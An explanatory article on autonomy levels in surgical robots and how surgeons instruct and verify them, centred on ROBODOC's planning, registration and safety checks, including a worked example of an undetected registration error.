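# Levels of autonomy in surgical robots, and whether a surgeon can instruct the machine and verify what it does

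## Surgical autonomy and the two questions of control

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, guides or moves instruments during an operation. Most surgical robots in hospitals copy the movements of a surgeon's hands. Others hold a drill guide at a chosen angle, and a smaller number cut bone, irradiate a tumour or remove tissue by themselves while a surgeon watches. *Concepts and Trends in Autonomy for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2022) put the number of surgical robots in daily use at over 4,000 and described them as telerobots under the full control of skilled surgeons. In this field, autonomy means the share of decisions and actions that passes from the surgeon to the machine. Engineers usually grade it from 0 to 5.

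Russell Taylor, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has worked on surgical robots for more than thirty years, first at IBM Research, where his group developed the bone-milling robot ROBODOC. In a December 2021 interview with Computer Vision News, he said that surgical robots raise two key questions. The first is how a person can tell the machine what to do in a way it can understand. The second is how that person can be sure the machine will do it safely and properly, and will not do something else. This section calls these the instruction question and the execution question. They are separate because a machine can follow a mistaken order exactly or make an error while carrying out a correct one.

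Taylor thought both questions were fairly straightforward at the two extremes of the field. At one extreme is teleoperation, in which the surgeon instructs the robot by moving a pair of control handles, and its instruments move the same way. At the other are radiation therapy machines and bone-preparation robots, for which clinicians plan everything beforehand on medical images. Once the plan is lined up with the patient on the table, "the system just does it", in Taylor's words, perhaps with some correction if the patient moves.

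The hard cases lie between the two, as when a surgeon who is operating interactively wants the robot to take over one step. The robot's model of the anatomy must then match what the surgeon sees, even though the tissue has been moving and changing since the operation began. According to Taylor, this requires real-time modelling, real-time computer vision and a much better understanding of surgical tasks, among other things. He expected machine learning to supply much of this, but saw a danger in it because learned systems "do not know what they do not know". He considered a robot's inability to recognise situations outside its training a key barrier.

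Participants in the workshop behind *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) still expected autonomy to arrive first in structured, image-guided and geometrically predictable procedures, such as those in orthopaedics and neurosurgery. This is a forecast by people in the field rather than a finding, but it fits Taylor's account of where the two questions of control are easy to answer.

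### From planning aid to acting machine

The least active computer systems in surgery are planning workstations. Joskowicz and Taylor (2001), in *Computers in Imaging and Guided Surgery*, describe a surgeon who plans the operation beforehand on a computer model of the patient, built from scans. Planning may only require picking a target for a brain biopsy, but in reconstructive surgery of the skull and face it may involve optimisation over tissue properties and mechanics. In both cases the surgeon can then do all of the physical work with hand tools, using the computer only for information.

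A navigation display makes that information available during the operation. In the neurosurgical system that Joskowicz and Taylor describe, staff attach frames with light-emitting diodes to the instruments and to the patient's rigid anatomy, and a stereoscopic camera tracks them. The surgeon touches known landmarks with a tracked probe so that the computer can match the scan to the patient. A screen then shows where the tool is relative to the anatomy. A surgeon taking a biopsy of a brain tumour can drill straight towards the tumour without first opening the skull to look for it.

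Taylor, Menciassi and colleagues write in *Medical Robotics and Computer-Integrated Surgery* that navigation is often a better choice than a robot whose only job would be to put an instrument on a target chosen from images. Navigation is simpler and keeps the surgeon's own dexterity and sense of touch, but it cannot make the hand steadier or more accurate. The computer's part of the work can also still go wrong. If the scan is not matched correctly to the patient, the surgeon will steer the instrument towards the wrong place.

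A robotic tool guide aims the instrument for the surgeon. In 1985 Yik San Kwoh and his colleagues at a hospital in Long Beach, California, adapted an industrial arm, the PUMA 200, for brain biopsies. Roger Highfield's newspaper report *Ole* (December 1985), named after the arm's nickname, describes the procedure. Staff bolted the patient's head into a restraint and took cross-sectional X-ray images with a computed tomography (CT) scanner. Kwoh picked the target on the scan, and the computer calculated where that point lay relative to the arm. He guided the arm to an entry point, where it served as a guide for drilling through the skull, and the surgeon inserted the probe. A New York Times report of June 1985, reproduced on the blog *Surgical robotics archives* (2020), describes the arm holding and directing the drill and needle while the doctors supplied the force to push them through skull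 and brain.

Accounts differ on what the arm did once it was in place. Tufts University's *Robotic Assisted Surgery* describes it as turned off while the surgeon did the rest. Highfield wrote that it constantly checked the probe's course and kept it from going too deep, which would mean the arm did more than hold the probe in position. The accuracy figures also differ, with 1/2000 of an inch (about 0.013 mm) in the newspaper and within one millimetre in the Tufts account. The newspaper figure probably describes the bare arm, since imaging and alignment would add larger errors. Highfield also reported that operations fell from three hours to 45 minutes, but this was over seven cases, and he mentions no comparison group. Khanom, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *A Timeline of Clinical Applications of Robots in Cranial Neurosurgery*, attribute the project's end to safety rules about industrial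 robots working close to people.

Later robots use the same idea. Khanom and colleagues call a robot passive if it moves into position, either following a plan or pushed by the surgeon, and then locks there to hold a tool still, effectively powered off. Their table classes 16 of the 20 robots that surgeons have used inside the skull as passive, but their text describes two of the 16 as active, so the boundary is not sharp. The head suits such devices because the skull is solid and staff can fix it in place. Orthopaedic surgeons use similar arms to position a sleeve through which they drill or saw. With these arms, only the surgeon triggers the motorised tool, as *Integration of a surgical robotic arm to the connected operating room* explains, though some systems automatically cut the tool's power when they detect that a critical structure is at risk.

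In teleoperation, powered instruments move only as the surgeon's hands move. The dominant example is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot. The surgeon sits at a console with a stereo view of the inside of the body and works two handles, and robotic arms reproduce the movements through small incisions. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues call this transparent teleoperation, and they regard it as the key feature that won such robots regulatory approval. Because the machine makes no surgical decisions, the manufacturer has been able to argue that the surgeon is entirely responsible unless something breaks. Attanasio and colleagues add that only two of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company had reached trial by 2016. This is better evidence that the argument is commercially useful than that it is true, since lawsuits can be settled without anyone deciding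 who was at fault.

Teleoperation is the contrast case for more autonomous systems. It seems unproblematic because the surgeon instructs the machine and checks what it does at the same time. Taylor pointed out that the machine still has "a bunch of decisions" to make internally in turning a handle movement into the motion of several joints. But the surgeon watches the instrument tip the whole time and, if it goes somewhere unexpected, can correct the next movement within moments.

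Hands-on control is a variant without a console. The surgeon grips a tool that the robot is also holding, a sensor measures the surgeon's push, and the robot moves in response. Because a computer drives the motors, it can also block movement in certain directions, creating a barrier around a nerve or at the edge of a planned cut. Engineers call this kind of virtual boundary a virtual fixture or an active constraint.

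In the last mode, the robot moves the tool itself. The surgeon specifies the result, usually on images, and the computer works out the details of the motion. Taylor, Menciassi and colleagues include in their definition that the computer must obtain the surgeon's agreement before the robot moves. In practice, designers mix these modes. With ROBODOC, for example, the surgeon guided the arm by hand to a safe starting position, and the robot then milled the bone by itself under supervision.

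This order follows how much the machine does and has little to do with when each system appeared. The Long Beach arm guided needles about a decade before the first commercial navigation systems, and ROBODOC milled hip bones in patients in 1992, eight years before da Vinci introduced transparent teleoperation.

### Drilling one hole

The terms "plan", "registration" and "supervised execution" recur in accounts of robots that act on images. One example, drilling a hole in the skull, is enough to explain all three.

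The surgeon marks a target deep in the brain on a CT scan and chooses the drill's entry point and angle. Once the surgeon approves these choices, they become the plan, which exists only in the coordinates of the scan. It might place the target 62 mm from the left edge of the image and 40 mm from the top, but a robot beside the patient cannot locate the target from those numbers alone.

Registration computes where the patient lies in the robot's coordinates, so that the robot can convert the target marked on the scan into a position it can reach. It usually works by finding the same features on the scan and on the patient, such as pins in the bone or landmarks that someone touches with a probe.

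In supervised execution, the robot then drills the hole by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Long Beach arm never did this, and Highfield mentions automatic drilling only as a hope for the future.

Suppose the registration is wrong by 3 mm. The robot moves to the position it has computed, and its joint sensors confirm that it arrived. The drill goes in at the right angle and to the right depth, but 3 mm from where the surgeon wanted it, and the robot's records show no error. The supervising surgeon may well miss the error too, because nobody can see the target directly in this kind of surgery. Watching the drill is a good way to catch a gross failure, such as an arm swinging off to one side, but a poor way to catch a small error in the target. Catching a small error requires a check that does not depend on the registration, such as a new scan with the needle in place.

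Taylor, Menciassi and colleagues make much the same point about medical robots in general. They write that careful engineering can practically rule out a runaway arm, but that this "will do little good if the robot is badly registered" to the images. They also require that the surgeon understand how the robot will carry out the plan and be able to verify that it is doing so.

### The six levels of 2017

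Car engineers had a standard scale for automated driving before surgeons had one for robots. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, an editorial with twelve authors, Taylor among them, proposed a medical counterpart. They offered it as "one possible framework" to start a discussion, and it has since become the common reference. Its levels are these:

- Level 0, no autonomy. The robot follows the user's commands. Teleoperated robots belong here, even those that scale the surgeon's movements down, because the output still represents the motion the surgeon wanted.
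- Level 1, robot assistance. The robot gives mechanical guidance while the human keeps continuous control. The surgical example is a robot with virtual fixtures.
- Level 2, task autonomy. The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it. The surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors and intervenes if necessary.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The system generates strategies for a task, and the human selects one or approves the one that the system has selected. The robot can then work without close oversight.
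- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor. Yang and colleagues compare it to a robotic resident (a surgeon in training) who operates while a senior surgeon supervises.
- Level 5, full autonomy. A "robotic surgeon" performs an entire operation with no human needed. In 2017 the editorial placed this in the realm of science fiction.

Level 3 is the only level without a surgical example. The one device Yang and colleagues give as an example is a powered artificial leg, which senses that its wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention. It doesn't illustrate their definition very well, because the wearer neither picks nor approves a strategy. They also wrote that some devices and procedures had already reached Level 3, but did not name them.

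Two of the boundaries between levels matter most for existing machines. Between Levels 1 and 2, the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. Dental implant robots show the difference on nearly the same task. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes Level 1 systems in which the dentist holds the drill throughout while the robot steadies it and restricts where it can go. In Level 2 systems, the robot drills the hole in the jaw according to the plan, and the dentist supervises. In some of these, the dentist first positions the arm in the patient's mouth. In others, the robot also moves itself into the mouth after someone has defined the path in and out.

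At Level 1, a dentist gives thousands of small instructions and can correct each one with the next. At Level 2, the dentist gives one large instruction, which has to be right before the drilling starts, and can interrupt after that. This makes it harder to instruct the robot. Checking what it does also changes, because the dentist no longer feels the drill by hand and has to rely on watching, instruments, or the robot's own sensors.

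Levels 2 and 3 differ in who comes up with the strategy. In the skull example, a Level 2 surgeon marks the entry point and the target, and the robot drills between them. At Level 3 the software might propose three paths that avoid the blood vessels, and the surgeon would make the final choice. But a surgeon who judges a path without having drawn it may not know what the software left out of account. Attanasio and colleagues, who built their review on the 2017 scale, add the condition that a Level 3 robot can adjust the plan locally during the operation, which a Level 2 robot cannot.

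IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment, separates autonomy into four functions instead of giving it a single grade. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains, these are generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The machine takes over execution at Level 2 and option generation at Level 3, while selection can stay with the surgeon throughout. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) uses the four functions to specify a research system. The system's software would infer options from the surgeon's stated intent and the camera view, monitor the tissue and carry out small bounded movements. The surgeon would choose among options at the level of whole tasks and could override the robot at any moment.

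Reviewers sometimes disagree about a machine's level of autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* classifies teleoperation as Level 1, and *Surgery 4.0* classifies supervised bone milling as Level 4.

### What a level leaves open

Even an undisputed grade would not answer either of Taylor's questions, because it describes how the work is divided, not whether the instruction was correct or how anyone would find out if it was wrong.

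A passive tool guide has about as little autonomy as a robot can have. It moves to a position, locks, and leaves the drilling to the surgeon. But if somebody marked the wrong target, or the registration has slipped, the surgeon will drill through the guide into the wrong place. A virtual boundary has the same weakness, since it won't protect a nerve if the computer has the nerve in the wrong position. Some robots that only hold a camera, such as the endoscope holder AESOP, have taken spoken commands. Taylor, Menciassi and colleagues thought AESOP's voice recognition was very effective, but any voice recognition system can misinterpret a command, however little the robot does on its own.

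A robot that cuts by itself can be easy to check. A second person can inspect its complete plan before the robot touches the patient. If the target is bone, staff can clamp it in place. ROBODOC monitored cutting forces and bone motion as it worked, and either its controller or the surgeon could pause it. Afterwards, a scan can show how far the cavity departs from the plan. A teleoperated operation has no complete plan to compare the result with, because the surgeon decides much of the procedure along the way.

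Dental robots offer slight evidence that greater autonomy does not necessarily bring better registration. *Accuracy of dental implant placement using different dynamic navigation and robotic systems* compared active, semi-active and passive robots on model jaws. The semi-active robot recognised its registration markers automatically, but a person had to select them by hand for the passive robot and for the active one, which was the most autonomous of the three. These were design choices in three particular products, and another manufacturer could easily have made different ones.

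The level of autonomy still matters. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunction to grow as human oversight shrinks and the robot does more of the perceiving and deciding, which seems right, other things being equal. A surgeon watching a screen has to notice a problem before stopping the robot, and so reacts more slowly than one who holds the tool and can stop instantly. They also wrote that the robot still follows the physician's orders from Level 1 to Level 4, but fills in varying amounts of the detail. The robot can get those details wrong even when the physician's order was correct.

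The value of a check depends on where its information comes from. Designers commonly fit two position sensors to each joint and have the robot freeze or go limp if the sensors disagree. This detects a broken sensor but not a patient who has moved, because both sensors measure the arm. Engineers use the term common-cause error when a single fault corrupts both an action and the check on it, so that the check passes. The remedy is an independent check, which does not rely on the sensor, data or calculation being tested.

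*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that reports on a clinical robot give more than a single label and state who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions and who can override the system. Answering Taylor's questions about the machines from ROBODOC onwards takes slightly more information. One needs to know who decides what the robot will do and in what form the instruction reaches it, whether as a hand movement, an outline on a scan, a radiation dose or a spoken sentence. One also needs to know what somebody checks before and during the action, whether that check is independent of what it tests, and what happened when surgeons or laboratory researchers used the machine.

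## ROBODOC: turning a surgeon's CT plan into a cavity in bone

ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone (the femur) for the stem of an artificial hip. In a hip replacement, the surgeon cuts off the worn ball at the top of the femur, pushes a metal stem with a new ball on it down into the bone, and fits a matching cup in the pelvis. Some stems sit in cement, which fills the space around them. A cementless stem stays in place because bone grows into its surface, and gaps between the stem and the bone hinder that growth.

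Surgeons traditionally shape the cavity with a broach, a toothed tool that they drive into the bone with a mallet. *Image-directed robotic system for precise robotic surgery including redundant consistency checking*, a patent by Glassman, Hanson and colleagues that IBM filed in May 1990, cites a study that found gaps of 1 to 4 mm between implant and bone. The holes were 36% larger overall than the broach that had made them, so only 18 to 20% of the implant touched bone. These figures come from a single study, and the inventors had an interest in showing that the manual method was inaccurate. They also noted that the implant's final position depended as much on where the broach seated itself as on any decision by the surgeon. This matters for instruction because a surgeon using a mallet has no exact way to achieve a chosen position.

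IBM and the University of California, Davis, began a feasibility study in 1986, according to the lecture slides *ROBODOC® System for Total Hip and Knee Replacement*. The robot operated on its first dog on 2 May 1990. *An image-directed robotic system for precise orthopaedic surgery* (Taylor, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 1994) reports a trial on 26 dogs that needed new hips, and laboratory tests in which the robot improved the fit and placement of implants roughly tenfold over manual methods. The robot operated on its first human patient on 7 November 1992, at Sutter General Hospital in Sacramento. *Image‐Driven Robot Assists Surgeons with Total Hip Replacements* (Musits, Bargar and Carbone, 1993) describes ROBODOC as the first robot to take an active role in orthopaedic surgery. It took trials to find out whether the better fit achieved in the laboratory helped patients walk better.

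Jung's *ROBODOC® System*, an excerpt from a doctoral thesis, describes how the canine version, which engineers supervised, became one that surgical teams ran without them in trials authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Taylor and Peter Kazanzides, two of ROBODOC's designers, proofread the excerpt. Kazanzides also co-founded the manufacturer, Integrated Surgical Systems. The robot's design is unusually well documented because the people who built it wrote most of what is in print about it, but outsiders have contributed little.

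### What the surgeon specifies

The original procedure involved two operations. In the first, a surgeon screwed three metal pins into the femur, at the greater trochanter (the bony knob on the outside of the hip) and the condyles (the rounded ends of the bone at the knee). The patient then had a CT scan of the leg. Metal stands out against bone on CT, so the planning software could find the pins automatically and record their positions.

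The surgeon then planned the implant's placement on ORTHODOC, a workstation with a library of implant shapes based on the manufacturers' data. The surgeon picked an implant, saw it drawn over cross-sections of the patient's femur, and moved it until it was well placed, taking account of bone density among other things. The workstation saved a file recording the chosen implant, its planned position and the locations of the pins. In the later system, a tape or CD carried this file to the robot.

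The robot's controller worked out the cutter's movements from the implant's known geometry and the position the surgeon had chosen, using routines for producing each shape, so nobody had to draw a cutting path. Kazanzides, Fichtinger and colleagues (2008), in *Surgical and Interventional Robotics*, compare this to computer-aided manufacturing, in which the drawing of a part is also used to control the machine that makes it. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer knows what material is being cut, while a surgeon is less sure how hard a particular patient's bone is. Kazanzides (2008) explains that ROBODOC's cutting files were fixed, with speeds slow enough for hard bone, so milling took a long time. His remedy was to adjust the speed according to the measured cutting force, within limits written into the file.

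This form of instruction leaves very little room for error in interpretation, because the computer doesn't have to parse a sentence or generalise from a gesture. The implant the surgeon picks has a known shape, and six numbers specify its placement, three for position and three for orientation. The surgeon also sees the implant drawn inside the bone before anyone acts on the plan. Taylor's remark that with a planned procedure "the system just does it" is plausible here largely because the plan is so short.

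A surgeon can still choose a poor position or the wrong implant from the list, and the robot will mill that plan accurately. Somebody can also load the wrong patient's file. The later system checked its data for corruption and checked whether the details of each case were reasonable, but another patient's plan could pass both checks. A faulty implant shape in the library would be even harder to notice, because the picture on the screen and the cutter's path are both based on it. The 1990 design also let surgeons create a custom implant by entering structural features of the femur. The workstation then stored the new shape in the library, although no manufacturer's record existed for it.

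### Finding the bone on the table

The second operation starts like any other hip replacement. The surgeon opens and dislocates the hip, cuts off the ball and installs the cup. Staff then expose the pins and clamp the femur in a fixator, a frame rigidly attached to the robot's base. The robot then uses the pins to get the registration.

The surgeon fits a ball-tipped probe where the cutter will go and guides the arm by hand, using a force sensor at its wrist. The surgeon brings the ball roughly to the centre of a pin's top, then to a second spot a few millimetres back along the pin's axis. From these two positions, the controller estimates where the pin is and which way it points. The robot then finds three points on the top of the pin by touch, which define a plane and so give the pin's exact direction. Next it finds three points on the edge, which define a circle whose centre is the centre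 of the pin. The robot locates the other two pins in the same way, with less guiding by hand because it can use its earlier measurements.

The software now has two sets of coordinates for the same three pins. It converts any point v on the scan to the robot's coordinates as R·v + p, where R is a rotation that lines up the scan's axes with the robot's and p is a shift that moves the result into place. It calculates the R and p that bring the two sets of pins as close together as possible. Two pin centres would not be enough, since the bone could turn about the line between them without moving either. A third pin rules out this rotation, and so does the direction of one pin's axis, which a two-pin version of ROBODOC used.

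Before going on, the surgeon verifies that the robot places the tool tip accurately. Then the cutter replaces the probe, and another calibration check confirms that its bit sits correctly in the holder. The air-driven cutter mills out the cavity at 65,000 revolutions per minute. Afterwards the arm withdraws and powers down, and the surgeon puts in the implant and takes out the pins.

The slides describe pin-based registration as easy, very reliable and very accurate, if the pins are far enough apart. An error in locating one pin tilts the bone's calculated position, and the tilt is larger when the pins are closer together. If the robot locates one of two pins 1 mm off, and the pins are 400 mm apart, the calculated line between them turns by about 0.14 degrees. At 50 mm apart, the same error turns it by more than a degree. But the pins required an extra operation, and many patients had knee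 pain from them.

*ROBODOC achieves pinless registration* (Cohan, 2001) reports that users asked for a system that required only one operation. ROBODOC first operated on a hip without pins in March 1998. In the pinless method, which Integrated Surgical Systems called DigiMatch, the surgeon uses semi-automatic software to make a surface model of the femur from the CT scan. During the operation, the surgeon touches points on the exposed bone with a measuring arm, and the software fits these points to the model. The company noted in its 1998 patent that clinics could then take the scan at any convenient time, even months before surgery, whereas with pins the scan and surgery had to follow soon after the operation to implant them.

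Fitting a cloud of points is harder than matching pins, because nobody knows beforehand which point on the model each touched point corresponds to. Kazanzides and colleagues describe the most widely used method, iterative closest point. The software starts from a guess at the registration, pairs each touched point with the nearest spot on the model, computes a better registration from those pairs, and repeats. If the first guess is poor, it can produce a wrong registration. The shaft of the femur is close to a cylinder, so points from the shaft alone would fit almost equally well if the model were rotated around its long axis. ROBODOC's software therefore required the points to be well distributed. The pinless method also introduces possible errors in the surface model, the measuring arm, and the calibration between that arm and the robot. As with pins, the surgeon verifies the result before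 cutting.

### Four requirements and what enforced them

*Taming the bull* (Taylor, Paul and colleagues, 1991) reports that the veterinary surgeon who used the first system defined its requirements. Jung lists four safety requirements. The robot must never run away, meaning that no single hardware failure or system error may cause the software to lose control of the arm. It must never exert excessive force on the patient. The cutter must stay within a set envelope around the volume it is cutting, so that the hole is not shifted or misshapen. The surgeon must be in charge at all times, with timely information and the ability to stop the robot.

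Nearly all the checks that enforce these requirements work by stopping the robot. Kazanzides (2006), in *Surgical Robots and Phantom (Artifact) Devices*, distinguishes fail-safe machines, which can shut down when something breaks, from fault-tolerant ones such as aircraft, which have to keep working. ROBODOC can be fail-safe because, if it stops halfway through a cavity, the surgeon can take the cutter out and finish by hand.

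A runaway can begin with one bad sensor. Each joint has an encoder, which measures how far the joint has turned. The controller compares this with where the joint should be and drives the motor to close the difference. If the encoder fails, the difference never closes, and the motor keeps turning until the arm hits something. To prevent this, the controller intervenes if the error in a joint's position or speed goes outside a permitted range. A watchdog, which is a timer separate from the main program, protects against a computer failure. In the 1990 design, it cut power to the arm unless the controller confirmed every 16 milliseconds that the system was in order. This works because a crashed computer stops sending confirmations, even if it can't report the crash.

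A second encoder on each joint catches a subtler fault, in which the first encoder still works but has lost count. Glassman and colleagues mention redundant encoders only as a possible addition, while Jung lists them among the features of the later system. Kazanzides and colleagues warn that if both encoders are on the motor's shaft and the belt between motor and joint slips, their readings will match but give the wrong joint position.

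Even when a check works, the arm travels some distance before it stops. Kazanzides and colleagues give the largest possible error as

E + Vmax·ΔT + ΔPoff

where E is the disagreement that the software tolerates, Vmax·ΔT is the distance covered at top speed between one check and the next, and ΔPoff is how far the arm coasts after losing power. The total can come to several millimetres. Kazanzides considered this acceptable in ROBODOC's case as a passing glitch, even though the cavity as a whole had to be within 1 mm of its planned position, but not for a robot working near a critical structure. One way to shrink the total is to lower Vmax. The later ROBODOC limited the arm's speed and torque in software, on the reasoning that staff can stop a slow, weak robot before it does harm.

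For the second requirement, a dedicated processor calculated the force at the cutter's tip from the wrist sensor. The robot froze if the force exceeded about 1.5 kilograms-force (the weight of a 1.5 kg object) and lost power above about 3. In the later system, the lower limit also switched off the cutter, and the upper one cut power to both the arm and the cutter. The force rises if the cutter stalls, runs into soft tissue the surgeon has not cleared away, or passes from the spongy bone inside the femur to its hard outer shell. This check measures only how hard the tool and the patient press on each other, so it doesn't depend on the plan or the registration.

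Duplicating a part does not help if nobody can tell that one of the pair has failed. ROBODOC's own risk analysis found this problem with the solenoid valve that switches the cutter's air supply on and off. If the valve sticks open, the cutter might start while the surgeon is changing the bit. A second valve in line with the first would not solve this, because if one stuck open, the other would still turn the cutter on and off as normal, and the surgeon would be relying on a single valve without knowing it. The designers settled for an on-screen instruction to disconnect the air supply by hand before every change of bit.

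To meet the fourth requirement, the surgeon had a hand-held control. In 1990 this was a sterilised terminal, and later it was a five-button pendant with emergency pause and stop. Surgeons very often used the control simply to pause the robot, to check that all was well or refill an irrigation bottle. After any automatic freeze, the robot stayed still until the surgeon expressly allowed it to move again. A monitor showed the CT cross-section at the cutter's current depth, with the implant's outline drawn over it.

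The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* for the pinless version describes a tool that carries out the plan "under the direction of the surgeon". ECRI's *Product Review* (2014) is more specific, saying that at this stage the surgeon can pause, stop or recalibrate the robot but cannot physically control what it does.

### Watching the cutter and the bone

The third requirement, the envelope, needed more machinery. The controller could calculate the cutter's position from the joint encoders, but a check that used the same encoders would share their faults. The 1990 design therefore watched the arm from outside. A camera unit tracked eight infrared lights on a plate near the end of the arm, and a separate safety computer worked out from them where the cutter was. Glassman and colleagues write the calculation as

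Trk = Trc · Tcp · Tpk

Each T is a transformation, a rotation and a shift that together locate one object relative to another. Trc locates the camera (c) relative to the robot (r), Tcp locates the plate (p) relative to the camera, and Tpk locates the cutter (k) relative to the plate. Multiplying them in that order gives Trk, the cutter's location relative to the robot. Without any rotations, the multiplication would reduce to adding the shifts. For example, if the camera were 2,000 mm from the robot's base, the plate 1,200 mm back towards the base and the cutter another 100 mm back, the cutter would be 2,000 − 1,200 − 100 = 700 mm from the base.

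Only the middle term changes as the arm moves. The other two come from a calibration before surgery, in which the arm moves to a series of positions and the safety computer compares the camera's readings with the positions reported by the robot's controller. The camera is therefore a little less independent of the controller than it looks. If an encoder starts losing counts after the calibration, the camera and controller will disagree, which reveals the fault. But the calibration could partly compensate for an earlier error, such as a slightly wrong figure for the length of an arm segment, and so hide it. In *Bone motion tracking system*, a later patent from ROBODOC's manufacturer, Mittelstadt and Cohan describe a test that avoids this weakness. The arm touches several structures on a fixture, and the computer compares the spacing that the arm measures with the true spacing.

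The safety computer then tested whether the cutter was inside the safety volume, the region where it was allowed to be. The computer built this volume from a few simple solids, covering the cutter's entry path and the upper and lower parts of the implant, because it could quickly test whether a point was inside each solid and combine the results. In the 1990 design, the boundary lay about 1 mm beyond the furthest point that the cutter should reach. The computer ran three or four tests a second, so at normal cutting speeds a straying cutter travelled about 2 mm in total before it froze.

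The later system had a margin of 3 mm. Jung gives no reason for the difference, but the wider margin fits Kazanzides's view that a brief error of several millimetres is tolerable in this operation. Jung's partial list of safety features includes redundant encoders but no camera. It also says the safety volume was derived from the implant's geometry, independently of the file of cutting paths, so the robot would still stop if a corrupted file sent the cutter off to one side. The volume would not catch an error in the implant's shape, because the paths and the volume are both derived from it. In both versions, the volume only stops the robot when something has gone wrong, while some later robots use a similar boundary to restrain a tool in the surgeon's hand.

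The bone can move too. In the 1990 design, strain gauges between the femur and the fixator could readily detect slips of about 0.1 mm. With the fixator screwed directly to the bone, even 5 kilograms-force shifted the bone by only a few thousandths of a millimetre, so the inventors expected no significant movement. If the bone did slip, they preferred to have the robot find the three pins again rather than calculate a correction from the gauges.

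Experience seems to have made the manufacturer less confident. Mittelstadt and Cohan write that there are practical limits to how firmly a fixator can hold a femur. Members of the surgical team pull tissue aside with hand-held retractors, and a change in their pull can move the bone. Restarting after a large movement meant removing the cutter with its air hose and irrigation, locating the bone again and putting everything back. They proposed a jointed arm, attached to the bone at one end and the robot at the other, which would measure movement 10 to 100 times a second. The robot would carry on if the movement was below about half a millimetre or half a degree, update the registration by itself if it was larger, and shut down if it exceeded about 10 mm or 10 degrees. Updating the registration automatically is more convenient than stopping, but a false reading could then move the cut instead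 of only delaying the team.

### One degree of tilt

In 2006 Kazanzides listed four things that people fear from a surgical robot: that it will go out of control, be wildly inaccurate, be a few millimetres off, or be used incorrectly. As a developer, he worried most about errors of a few millimetres, because people find them hard to detect. The following hypothetical case shows how ROBODOC could make such an error.

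Suppose two of the pins are at the knee and one is at the hip. After the robot touches the two knee pins, somebody shifts a retractor and the femur tilts by 1 degree, pivoting on the hip pin. The robot then touches the hip pin and computes the registration using the old positions of the knee pins. The registration is exactly right at the hip pin but 1 degree out in direction, so the error grows with distance from that pin. At a point 150 mm away, near the bottom of the planned cavity, the error is 150 × π/180, or about 2.6 mm. The system's specification for placement error was less than 1.0 mm.

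Mittelstadt and Cohan describe a check that works for most bone movements but not for this one. The computer compares the distances between the pins that the robot measures with those from the CT scan, and a difference means that the bone moved between one touch and the next. Turning the bone about a pin goes undetected because it does not change any other point's distance from that pin.

The safety volume cannot catch the error either. Call the faulty registration T′, and suppose the plan calls for the cutter to be at point q on the scan, where the safety volume is V. The robot sends the cutter to T′q. If it uses the same registration to place the safety volume, the volume goes to T′V. The safety computer then tests whether T′q is inside T′V, which is true exactly when q is inside V. The result doesn't depend on the registration, so the check would still pass if the tilt were 10 degrees.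 This common-cause error defeats part of the surgeon's third requirement, which was meant to prevent a systematic shift of the hole.

The width of the margin has nothing to do with it. If an independent measurement had placed the safety volume correctly, a 1 mm margin would have caught a 2.6 mm deviation, but a 3 mm margin would not have.

The camera can't detect a registration error because it tracks the cutter relative to the robot, not the bone. The encoder readings still match each other. The monitor can show the cutter in the planned position even when it is misplaced in the bone, because the software uses the same registration to draw the cutter on the CT image. A surgeon watching the milling can see the top of the femur, where the error is small, but not the bottom of the cavity, where it is largest.

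Some of the other checks could reveal the tilt. The strain gauges would detect the movement if the computer was already reading them when the bone shifted, but if it began reading them only at the start of milling, it would take the tilted position as zero. The force sensor might stop the robot if the misplaced cutter ran into the bone's hard outer shell, but a cavity can be 2.6 mm out of place without touching the shell.

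The surgeon's best chance to catch the error is the test of the tool tip before cutting, because it compares the robot's calculation with the actual bone. Glassman and colleagues do not specify where the surgeon should make this test, but in this case the location determines whether it reveals the error. The tip will land exactly where it should at the hip pin but miss by about 7 mm at a knee pin 400 mm away, which anyone would notice. The test is therefore most sensitive far from the last pin touched, so going back to the first pin would be a sensible habit. The surgeon's verification in the pinless method serves the same purpose, and presumably has the same weakness if the surgeon tests only the small area of bone that supplied the points.

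The surgeon can't tell from the implant's fit whether the cavity is at the wrong angle, because the stem fits snugly as long as the cavity has the right shape. Researchers have sometimes measured the result on a CT scan after surgery, but Kazanzides and colleagues note that such scans may lack the contrast needed and expose the patient to more radiation. Developers therefore do most of their accuracy tests on phantoms, objects that imitate the relevant anatomy and have features at precisely known positions.

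Two measures from these tests are easy to confuse. Fiducial registration error is the typical mismatch left over at the pins themselves after the software has found its best fit:

FRE = √( (1/N) · Σ ‖bₖ − T·aₖ‖² )

where aₖ and bₖ are the positions of pin k on the scan and in the robot's coordinates, N is the number of pins and T is the registration. Target registration error is the mismatch at a point that played no part in the registration. For the tilted femur, the first is zero, since three pins with the correct spacing fit perfectly, and the second is 2.6 mm at the bottom of the cavity. A surgeon who saw only the first figure would have every reason to start cutting. A phantom test that measures the second can show how accurate the robot is under good conditions, though not whether somebody moved a retractor on the day. Nor, as Kazanzides and colleagues point out, does higher accuracy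 necessarily benefit the patient, and often only a clinical trial can settle that.

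## ROBODOC in patients: what the trials and court cases showed

Surgeons expected ROBODOC's accuracy to help patients because a closer fit should help bone grow onto the stem, and a stem in exactly the planned position should bear the body's weight better. Doctors hoped the implants would last longer as a result, according to *Robodoc*, a history of the robot in Germany (Caetano da Rosa, 2007). German hospitals bought most of the robots, and about 10,000 patients there had a ROBODOC operation between 1994 and 2004.

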